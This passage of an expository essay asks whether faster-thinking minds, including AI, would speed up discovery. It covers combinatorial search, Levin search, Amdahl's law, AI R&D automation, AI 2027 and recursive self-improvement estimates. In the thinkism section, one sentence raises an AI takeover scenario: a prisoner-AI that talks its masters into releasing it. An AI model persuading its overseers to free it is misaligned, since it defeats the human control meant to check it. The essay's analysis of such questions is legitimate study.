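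Another example is CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Scientists first noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987, suggested an immune function in 2005 and confirmed it by experiment in 2007. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna showed how to aim the system at a chosen piece of DNA, and Virginijus Šikšnys and his colleagues in Lithuania independently reached much the same result. The idea therefore occurred to more than one group, about five years after biologists understood what CRISPR did. Wolf says that scientists took 25 years to see the wider use, because he dates their knowledge of the immune function to the 1980s.

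Questions are also easy to produce. A fast mind could take a textbook with 10,000 statements and ask whether everybody is wrong about each one. If it thought about each for an hour, it would finish the book in an hour of clock time at k = 10,000. But nearly all the statements would be true, and an hour of thought is not long enough to overturn a false one, so the mind would still have to choose which questions to spend ten years on.

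### Trying every combination

A very fast mind might try every possibility instead of choosing among them. Suppose it knows a million concepts and looks for new ideas by combining them. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples of n concepts. If a person needs ten seconds to consider one combination, a mind at k = 10,000 can consider 1,000 a second. The table also includes a million copies running at k = 50, which may be easier to build.

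| Concepts joined | Possible combinations | One mind, k = 10,000 | One mind, k = 1,000,000 | A million copies, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 16 years | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5 million years | 53,000 years | 1,100 years |
| 4 | 4 × 10²² | 1.3 trillion years | 13 billion years | 260 million years |

Copies do well at this search because they can examine different combinations without waiting for each other's results. But even a million copies can't get beyond combinations of three concepts, and natural selection joins at least four: offspring vary, they inherit their parents' traits, more are born than can survive, and the Earth is very old.

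Ten seconds is also far too short to find out whether an idea is good. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was still in doubt after a trial. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modeled an economy in which people make new ideas by combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to turn an abundance of possible ones into something usable.

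The economist Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones who studied inventors) develops this argument using recipes. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or out of it, so N ingredients give 2ᴺ recipes. With 300 ingredients there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In his model, research consists of evaluating recipes. As with the bits in a program, each new ingredient doubles the number to check, so a millionfold speed-up allows only about 20 more ingredients to be covered in the same time.

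The benefit of checking more recipes may also grow slowly. Jones treats each recipe's productivity as a random draw. If most recipes are poor and very good ones are exponentially rare, the best of a million will be about 14 times as productive as the average recipe, and the best of a trillion about 28 times. Checking a million times as many recipes would then only double the productivity of the best one. The gain would be larger if outstanding recipes were less rare.

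### A search that always succeeds

There is a method that will find the answer to any problem, provided that an answer exists and a computer can check it. The computer scientist Leonid Levin published it in 1973. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 is a suitable problem, because it takes some searching to find 83 and 97, but a single multiplication confirms them. Levin's search, as Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes it, works like this:

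1. List all possible programs, written as strings of zeros and ones.
2. Run them side by side, giving a program l bits long a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time, and an 11-bit program gets half as much.
3. Whenever a program produces an output, check whether it solves the problem.
4. Stop at the first output that does.

Because the list is endless, a practical version works in rounds, and each round admits longer programs and doubles the running time of the ones already there. Suppose that some program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It gets one step in every 2ˡ, so the whole search takes at most

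2ˡ × t steps.

Nobody has to know this program in advance or understand why it works, so to that extent calculation can supply a missing idea. But each extra bit in the program doubles the upper limit on the search time. The next table gives this limit for a program that needs 1,000 steps on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| Length of the program | Ordinary computer | Computer a million times faster |
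|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 13 days | 1 second |
| 60 bits | 37,000 years | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 38 billion years | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10¹⁶ years | 40 billion years |

As in any blind search through programs, a millionfold speed-up makes up for only about 20 bits of missing insight. Twenty bits are enough to pick one concept out of a million, so the speed-up lets the search include roughly one more concept, as it did with pairs and triples. A hint that ruled out all but one in a million of the possible programs would help just as much. *Searching for Bobby Fisher*, a blog post on Levin's method, calls the factor 2ˡ "ridiculously large" in most cases.

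Hutter found a way to reduce that factor to 5. His algorithm looks for mathematical proofs that a program solves the problem quickly, then spends most of its time running the fastest program it has found. The algorithm has a fixed delay at the start, which roughly doubles with each extra bit in the proof. The delay doesn't grow with the size of the task, so the algorithm would save time on a large enough one, but Hutter admits that the delay is tremendous.

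The method also requires a precisely stated problem, and Hutter says that it does not help at all with poorly specified ones. Nobody in 1774 could have written a quick test for the correct theory of burning. One of Deutsch's readers offered a partial answer, suggesting that a computer could check proposed explanations of dark matter against existing data without any new experiment. Such a check would rule out many theories, but it would also accept every wrong theory that happened to fit the data, as phlogiston fitted much of what chemists knew.

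Levin's search is blind, however, and the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A method for finding the factors of 8,051 is short in a language that has division, and much longer in one that can only add 1. Someone who has the right concepts can therefore write the answer in fewer bits. Each useful concept a mind acquires makes some later discoveries easier, and the case for recombination depends on this.

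### New ideas from old ones

One of Deutsch's readers wrote that "creativity is just search", guided by experience with similar problems. Another answered that this was correct but unhelpful, like saying that dark matter is just physics. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, proposed something more specific in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), which asks why language models that know so much had apparently made no major breakthrough. One possible reason is that a model works only when somebody gives it a task. People go on thinking when they have nothing to do, and ideas sometimes come to them about things they haven't considered for years.

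He suggests that the brain may be joining memories at random in the background, and that a computer could do the same. His daydreaming loop draws two items from a store of knowledge. One model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy or a testable hypothesis. A second model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The loop adds the best results to the store, where they can be used in later combinations, and draws again.

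Adding results to the store is a good way to deal with the explosion of triples. To join A, B and C, the loop can combine A with B, save the result, and later combine that with C. Suppose it goes through all the pairs of a million concepts in 16 years and keeps one pair in a million, which gives it 500,000 new ideas. Trying each of these with the old concepts and with one another would take about 20 more years at the same speed, while an exhaustive search of triples would take five million years.

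This works only if the halfway idea is interesting enough to keep. Gunpowder meets that condition, since saltpetre and charcoal burn fiercely together even without sulphur. A combination lock doesn't, because two correct numbers out of three won't open it. Gwern thinks combinations like this may be too rare to worry about, but that is a guess. People who think discovery needs ideas no one has yet had would say that the greatest discoveries are the ones with no halfway idea worth keeping.

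Almost all random pairs are useless, so the loop is expensive. Gwern guesses, from how much background thinking people might do, that it could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary work, and perhaps 100 times as much for a language model. Few customers would pay this "daydreaming tax" for an occasional insight. Trying only related concepts would cut the cost, but it would leave out the most distant pairs, which may be the valuable ones.

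A bigger difficulty is that the critic makes mistakes. Gwern relies on good ideas often being easier to recognise than to have. But suppose that one pair in a million is good, and that the critic accepts every good one and wrongly accepts one bad one in a thousand. Out of 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, it would accept 500,000 good ideas and about 500 million bad ones. A second, independent critic with the same accuracy would cut the bad ones to about 500,000. But a mind that reviews its own work is not independent, and may accept the same bad idea every time. Gwern warns that the process is "dangerously self-adversarial", since a long enough search will find bad ideas that the critic accepts.

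A human emulation wouldn't need this loop, because its copied brain would presumably daydream already. If a person has one brilliant idea in a 50-year career, the emulation might have one every 44 hours at k = 10,000. This assumes that it keeps finding fresh material and takes breaks. Gwern has noticed that his stray thoughts stop when he concentrates and return in a rush when he rests.

Some hard problems may not need a brilliant idea. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a software developer describes two kinds of large project. In one, a clever restatement of the problem makes it manageable. In the other, he keeps working until nothing is left to do, and he can never say when he got past the difficulty. A fast mind would be well suited to the second kind.

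### When several people have the same idea

Two people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which should seldom happen if discoveries depended on rare flashes of insight. Alfred Russel Wallace thought of natural selection in 1858 without knowing that Darwin had been working on the theory for 20 years. Both men had collected animals on remote islands, and both had read Malthus. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus about ten years apart. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently.

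Simultaneous discoveries may happen because an idea becomes fairly easy to have once its ingredients are available, in which case a fast mind that had read everything would find many new ideas. But they can also happen when researchers overlook many ideas. Suppose 1,000 researchers each hit at random on one of 1,000 possible discoveries. On average, 264 of the discoveries will occur to two or more people, 368 to exactly one, and 368 to nobody. A historian would find hundreds of simultaneous discoveries but couldn't count the discoveries that everybody missed.

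This suggests that faster thinking would help if the missed discoveries are as easy to make as the others. With ten times as many attempts, the expected number of misses falls from 368 to less than one. But some ideas may be much harder to have than others, and we can't learn anything about ideas that nobody has had from lists of simultaneous discoveries.

People can also make the same discovery without having the same idea. Carl Scheele, a Swedish chemist, made oxygen before Priestley did and, like Priestley, explained it with phlogiston. Lavoisier, rather than either of them, understood what the discovery meant.

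The ingredients of a discovery can also go unused for a long time. In the early 1820s John Goss, an English gardener, crossed peas with different-coloured seeds and found that one colour disappeared in the first generation and came back in the second. He described the peas but never counted them, although that would have taken only an afternoon. Mendel later saw the same pattern, counted 6,022 yellow seeds and 2,001 green ones, noticed that the ratio was about three to one, and worked out why. Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns each reported the pattern again in 1900, 34 years after Mendel published it. Their reports look like another case of an idea whose time had come, but Goss's observation was by then nearly 80 years old.

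## The view that experiments and other people set the pace

People who hold the fifth view think a fast mind would work at about the pace of its experiments, and of the people who have to build, check or permit things, even if it had every idea it needed. Mendel, for example, could grow only one generation of peas a year. At k = 10,000 he could have analysed each harvest in minutes, but he would have waited nearly a year for the next one, which would have felt to him like about 10,000 years.

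### Thinkism

In 2008 the writer Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, used the word *thinkism* for the belief that enough intelligence alone can solve a problem. He was arguing against people who expected a superhuman AI to cure ageing soon after it arrived. Kelly thought no mind could work out how human cells age just by reading everything in print and thinking about it, because the answer depends on data that nobody has collected. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. He expected AI to speed up discovery, but not to produce many cures in its first week.

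Porcino, in *Kevin Kelly on Thinkism*, takes the argument to mean that a very intelligent AI couldn't take over the world just by thinking. That doesn't follow so easily, because Vinge's prisoner, who talks his masters into releasing him, needs conversations with them but hardly any experiments.

The Covid-19 vaccines fit Kelly's argument well. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. An infinitely fast designer would have saved only two of the 342 days between publication and authorisation. However, years of earlier research went into that design, and a fast mind might have finished much of it sooner.

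One reply to Kelly is that a fast mind could simulate experiments instead of waiting for them. Forecasters can simulate ten days of weather in about an hour. Living things are much harder to simulate. In 2010 David Shaw and his colleagues simulated one millisecond of a small protein's motion, which took a specially built supercomputer months, billions of times longer than the motion itself. A simulation also contains only what its builders knew to put in, as titotal's computer-generated grass showed.

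Another reply is that people already have data they haven't fully used. The Hubble telescope photographed a star called HR 8799 in 1998. Ten years later, astronomers using other telescopes found planets around it. David Lafrenière and his colleagues then found one of those planets in the old photograph by removing the star's glare more carefully. A fast mind might have developed that method in 1998. But Lafrenière's team already knew where to look, and any method would still have needed the photograph.

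A fast mind could also choose its experiments better. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus, and a test takes a day. Testing one sample a day could take 999 days. If the laboratory mixes half the samples together and tests the mixture, it learns which half contains the virus, and by halving again each day it finishes in ten days. It can finish in one day by numbering the samples in binary and making ten mixtures, one for each digit position. Each mixture contains the samples that have a 1 in that position. The laboratory tests all ten mixtures at the same time, and the positive results show which digits of the infected sample's number are 1s.

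An afternoon of thought therefore saves almost three years of waiting. More thought can't reduce the wait below one day, though, and the method gives the wrong answer if two samples contain the virus. The battery company in the first example has a similar limit. If every electrolyte its chemists proposed worked, it would get twelve usable ones a year instead of one, but more thinking couldn't raise that number any further.

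### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), treats the problem as one of economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much if it has run out of planes. He suggests asking in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He imagines millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and lists five things that would still limit them:

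- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until the last one has finished.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so small errors in measuring them soon ruin any forecast.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
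- **Physical laws.** No signal travels faster than light, for example.

Chaos sharply limits how far ahead even a very intelligent mind can predict. If the error in a forecast grows tenfold every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately makes the forecast useful for only three more days.

Amodei thinks these limits would be severe at first, but that AI would gradually find ways round many of them. It might help biologists learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or help physicists build a bigger accelerator. He concludes that AI could make biology and medicine advance about ten times faster than usual, though Wolf disputed this. Amodei also expects AI that improves AI to matter less than many people think, because other factors would limit its effects outside AI.

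His tenfold figure is an informed guess. Nothing in the list rules out three or thirty times the usual pace, and it is hard to predict which obstacles a very capable mind would overcome. Still, he expects millions of geniuses working up to 100 times faster than people to speed up biology only tenfold, so he clearly expects them to spend a lot of time waiting.

Research is also only one source of economic growth. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 10 per cent of US productivity growth to private research and development, and about 50 per cent to giving workers more equipment and other capital. Even with many new inventions, a country would still have to build the factories to produce them.

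### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out how little a computer gains from extra processors if part of its work can't use them. The formula that now has his name applies to any project where only one part gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the project's original time spent on the part that gets faster, which for a fast mind is thinking. That part runs k times faster, and the remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The whole project finishes S times faster.

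Suppose a project takes a person 100 weeks, with 90 weeks of thinking and 10 weeks of waiting for tests, so p = 0.9. At k = 1,000, the thinking takes 0.09 weeks, or about 15 hours. The whole project then takes 10.09 weeks, which is 9.9 times as fast. If thinking made up only half of the original 100 weeks, the project would finish about twice as fast.

| Share of time spent thinking (p) | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 1,000 | Infinite speed |
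|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 8.5× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 34× | 91× | 100× |
| 99.9% | 9.9× | 48× | 500× | 1,000× |

When thinking takes 90 per cent of the time, raising k from 50 to infinity speeds up the project by less than a fifth. Halving the time the tests take, while k stays at 50, makes it almost twice as fast. The formula would give Amodei's tenfold estimate for biology if people spent 90 per cent of their time thinking and machines reduced that time to nothing, although he doesn't derive it this way.

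The formula assumes that the fast mind follows the same plan as the slow one. A person might run a test to save an hour of thought. A fast mind has hardly any reason to save thinking time, so it would think more and test less, and p would rise. The next table shows how this might affect the 100-week project at k = 1,000.

| Plan | Thinking, in human weeks | Testing, in weeks | Total time, in weeks | Speed-up over the original project |
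|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 10.1 | 9.9× |
| Ten times the thought, a quarter of the tests | 900 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 29× |
| A hundred times the thought, a quarter of the tests | 9,000 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 8.7× |

With ten times the thought, p rises from 0.9 to 0.997, and the formula gives a speed-up of 265. But that is relative to a person who also spends 900 weeks thinking to save seven and a half weeks of tests. Relative to a person who follows a sensible plan, the speed-up is 29. Even a very fast mind can think for too long, because the plan with a hundred times the thought takes it longer than the original plan.

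The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on how many tests thinking can replace. Computer chip designers already check most of their work in simulation. In medicine, about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, even though chemists and biologists have usually worked on them for years beforehand. A mind that could predict half of those failures would save a lot of time, but it would have to learn to do so from the results of earlier trials.

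### Fast researchers and slow corporations

AI research should be unusually easy to reorganise, because most of its experiments happen inside computers. But the experiments need many chips, which don't run any faster when researchers think faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while the final training of its models took 10 per cent. Training a large model can also take months, which is one reason Ord expects improvement cycles to have a minimum length. Forethought treats these two delays as the main obstacles to a runaway in AI software, but argues that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If that continues, a runaway could happen even with a fixed number of chips.

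In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) use three imaginary companies to ask how much it would help if researchers worked faster. All three companies have the same total computation, measured in years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
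| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median | Like today's companies after rapid hiring | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times faster than a person, so each does 50 years of work in a calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp did in its week. He argues that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should help about as much as moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. He concludes that AutomatedCorp would make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do badly, but that AutomatedCorp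 would do little better than NormalCorp, has to explain why the second move would help so much less than the first.

Greenblatt and Lifland consider the possibility that today's companies have roughly the right mixture of researchers and chips, so that slower researchers would hurt a lot and faster ones would help only a little. Water affects a wheat crop in a similar way. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the crop, but a farmer with a hundred times as much would gain very little. Greenblatt doubts that this explanation is right, because the computation available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years and researchers went on making good use of it. He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. They could make the same argument, and they would be wrong to conclude that thinking at human speed wouldn't help them.

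The example of the aliens shows that people can't assume they are at the point where speed stops helping, but it doesn't show that they are far from it. NormalCorp has 2,500 H100-years of compute for each year of a researcher's work. AutomatedCorp has one, so its researchers would have to learn a great deal from much smaller experiments.

A commenter on the *Slow corporations* post thought this was the real difficulty. In the commenter's view, progress is limited by the number of experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, and that number hasn't grown with computation because the best models have grown too. The commenter asked whether researchers could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which might have been too weak to show whether the methods worked. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp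 could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would lose about four years of algorithmic progress, which a company moving 20 times faster could recover in a few months. Neither knew how well results from small models would carry over to large ones.

### Does AI 2027 bet against Amdahl's law?

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, relies on speed-ups far greater than 20-fold. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critical post from the same month, sets out the forecast's main estimates. The forecasters first estimated how long people would take to move from one kind of AI to the next without AI assistance or more chips, and then how much AI would speed up that work.

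| From | To | Years for people alone | Speed-up at the start | Years at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that beats the best coders | AI that beats the best AI researchers | 3.4 | 5× | 0.7 |
| AI that beats the best AI researchers | AI vastly better at AI research | 19 | 25× | 0.8 |
| AI vastly better at AI research | AI much better than people at every mental task | 95 | 250× | 0.4 |

More than a century of research would therefore take less than two years, and even less if the work also speeds up during each stage. The forecasters expected the speed-up to reach 2,000 by the end. That is possible only if the parts of the work that didn't get faster originally took no more than 0.05 per cent of the time, or about one hour in a working year.

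The post's author thought this implausible, because building a model involves many activities, such as cleaning data, writing tests and managing training runs. Suppose there are 200 of them and each takes at least 0.1 per cent of the work. If AI is no help with ten of them, at least 1 per cent of the work doesn't get faster, and progress can speed up at most a hundredfold.

*AI 2027* had already answered a version of this objection. If experiments take half of researchers' time and AI can't speed them up at all, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of two, assuming the researchers run the same experiments. But if AI chooses much better experiments, each one produces more progress, and the total gain can be greater than two. The critic replied that not every slow activity has a similar substitute, and that AI would probably learn to choose experiments well only at a late stage.

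In the comments, Greenblatt pointed out that the forecast defines an AI that beats the best researchers as one that can do their whole job, so no activities are left that need people. A commenter applied this to the ten difficult activities. If AI systems are no better than people at them but work 30 times faster, those activities also finish 30 times sooner, and the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. The post's author agreed that the argument from Amdahl's law came mainly from misunderstanding these definitions.

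That settles the narrow dispute in favour of *AI 2027*, but defining such a system doesn't make it exist. If the last few activities are hard to automate, the system will take longer to build. Speed also doesn't help with an activity the AI does badly. A very fast researcher with poor judgement would use the chips to run useless experiments.

Greenblatt thought the critic should have concentrated on chips. In pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no chips, a billion copies of each of the world's thousand best mathematicians, all running 1,000 times faster, should make progress more than 1,000 times faster. AI researchers also need results from experiments, so they would have to get far more out of each experiment. Greenblatt guessed that a company's best researchers use computation ten times better than its typical ones, and that an AI might be as much as 100 times better than the best.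 The second guess extrapolates far beyond what any researcher has achieved.

### How much AI has sped up the work

By 2026 there were measurements as well as guesses, although most of the measurements came from companies that sell AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published several of its internal measurements in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
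|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80%, up from a few per cent in early 2025 | Gives no idea how much the code mattered |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 figure | Counts quantity, and "almost certainly" exaggerates productivity |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output with the model Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times as much as without AI (median of 130 people) | People had to guess what they would have done without AI |
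| Speeding up a small training program, April 2026 | 52 times faster; a skilled person reaches 4 times in four to eight hours | People had fixed the goal and the checks in advance |
| Suggesting a better next step than a researcher took, April 2026 | 64% of 129 cases | All were cases where the researcher had gone off course, and another Claude model was the judge |

Some of the extra code was for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one type of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Such work is useful, but it doesn't mean the next model arrives eight times sooner.

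Claude also ran a research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computation. If each person worked a 40-hour week, the agents spent ten times as many hours, so this is partly a gain in throughput. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring method, and the results didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

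The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that faster coding has made human review the bottleneck at Anthropic, which calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. If a change once took five hours to write and one hour to review, an AI that writes it instantly makes the work six times faster at most. Anthropic has started to automate the review too. In a check on past failures of its claude.ai service, the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, which helps but leaves the rest for someone or something else to find.

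Anthropic accepts that people are still better than AI at choosing which problems matter. It argues that this may not hold AI back much, because great new ideas in AI research come years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. This is a serious answer to the view that discovery needs missing ideas, at least in that field. If Anthropic is right, progress also depends more on how quickly a company can run experiments, so the argument supports the fifth view more than the fourth.

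Staff estimates need particular caution. In early 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked technical workers how much AI had increased their productivity, and they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In an earlier METR trial, Joel Becker and colleagues (2025) randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The AI models in that trial are now badly out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raises this problem with Anthropic's use of staff surveys.

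### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether gains like these could feed an acceleration that needs no extra people or chips. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. In their model, progress keeps speeding up if

(a) × (b) × (c) > 1,

where

- (a) is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
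- (b) is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- (c) is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

Each is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, while research staff and computation for experiments have also roughly tripled, so they set (a) at 1. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and put (c) at about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if (b) is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a model one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

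Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no advantage then and makes them four times as productive now, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is roughly 4. That is below the threshold, which AI would have reached only by making researchers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

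A loop that can't sustain itself may still speed up progress a lot. At 9 per cent per point, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms would then lead to another 0.56 per cent, then another 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. That is more than twice the progress there would be without the loop, but it would still depend on adding people and chips.

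The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points, and the recent figure may be higher. If researchers gained nothing over the first eight points and the whole fourfold increase came over the last eight, each of those last eight points added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the same calculation gives 9 per cent. The answer therefore depends on how much AI helps researchers and when that help arrived, and nobody has measured either well. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, also found the existing evidence too weak to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

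Even a loop that passes the test might soon stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI eliminated the computation for that process, overall efficiency would at most double, which is Amdahl's law again. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI may improve fastest at work where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and making programs run faster, while other abilities improve more slowly.

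The lack of an obvious acceleration so far is only weak evidence that none has started. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, which gives a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next. But if the number were 1.1 and each generation took four months, those effects would take more than two years to double, and most people would notice nothing unusual at first. Spending more on chips can also produce fast progress even when the number is below 1.

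Cunningham and another economist who worked on the model wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they didn't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The best way to find out would be for an AI company to give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more chips and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting by asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, with twice the chips, and with both.

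## Does more thinking time buy better answers?

Nobody has run that experiment on research teams, but a similar one is easy to run on an AI model. Its owners can leave the trained model unchanged and vary only its test-time compute, the computation it uses to answer. Psychologists can't do this with people, who get tired and bored, learn between tests, and can't fit 10,000 hours of thinking into a week. A model that does 100 times as much reasoning before its deadline is a rough stand-in for a mind with k = 100. If its answers keep improving, that supports the view that speed is enough. If they level off, and a better-trained model then solves the problems it failed, the first model probably lacked something other than time.

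### Thinking for longer and trying again

A language model can use extra computation in two ways. It can reason for longer, writing out and checking more steps before it answers. This requires serial speed, because each step builds on the last. It can also make many separate attempts at the same problem, which requires only throughput, because copies of the model can make the attempts at the same time.

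A short formula gives the value of repeated attempts. Let q be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.001, a thousand attempts succeed 63 per cent of the time. With q = 0, no number of attempts ever does.

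| Chance per attempt (q) | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A problem becomes solvable at around 1/q attempts. (Levin's search is an extreme case, in which q halves with every extra bit in the program.)

Much of the disagreement about speed and missing ideas is over the bottom two rows. Priestley had about 1,565 weeks between discovering his gas and his death. Suppose he had made a fresh attempt to explain it every week, and each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance (q) of producing Lavoisier's explanation. His overall chance of success would have been 0.16 per cent. At k = 10,000 he would have had nearly 16 million attempts and would almost certainly have succeeded, but if q were zero, he would have failed at either speed.

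Failures alone can't show which of these was true. After 10,000 failures, q could still be 3 in 10,000, because a solver with that chance of success on each attempt would fail all 10,000 about 5 per cent of the time.

Priestley would also have had to recognise the right explanation when he reached it. If a thousand attempts contain one right answer, somebody has to pick it out. A vote among the attempts won't find it, because voting works only when the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one. An imperfect check may also fail, because when right answers are rare it can accept far more wrong ones, as the critic in Gwern's daydreaming loop could with bad ideas. Repeated attempts are therefore most useful in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests.

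### Thinking time in games

Games have a built-in check too, because the rules decide who wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), the AI researcher Andy Jones studied Hex, in which two players each try to join opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. He trained AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learns only by playing itself. AlphaZero uses test-time compute to search possible moves before each turn.

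Jones found that a program with less training could make up for it by searching more, and that the tradeoff followed a simple rule. He hadn't expected it to be so easy to substitute one for the other. His explanation was that search only has to deal with the position on the board, while training has to prepare the program for every position that might come up.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) uses some of Jones's results to isolate the effect of thinking time. Search during training stayed at 64 positions per move and only search during play varied, so all the differences in strength came from thinking for longer. Strength followed a smooth curve, and a formula fitted to part of that curve accurately predicted the rest.

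Each further gain takes more computation than the last, however. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that a Hex program's Elo rating rises with the logarithm of its training computation, so every tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. Other researchers found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago.

Jones suggested a simple model that fits this. Each player has a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, and the player with the better strategy wins. A player with twice as much computation as its opponent has the best strategy, and so wins, in two-thirds of games. With ten times as much, it wins ten out of eleven.

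Hex is a very good case for speed, because these programs get their knowledge from training, and thinking time could replace some of that training. But a search can in principle reach every legal move in Hex. Unlike Priestley, a Hex program never lacks a concept it needs to state the answer, even when it is very unlikely to find the winning move.

### Thinking time in language models

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models attempt the same problems many times. The share of problems that a model solved at least once kept growing as the number of attempts increased by a factor of 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug reports from real software, one model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system fixed 43 per cent.

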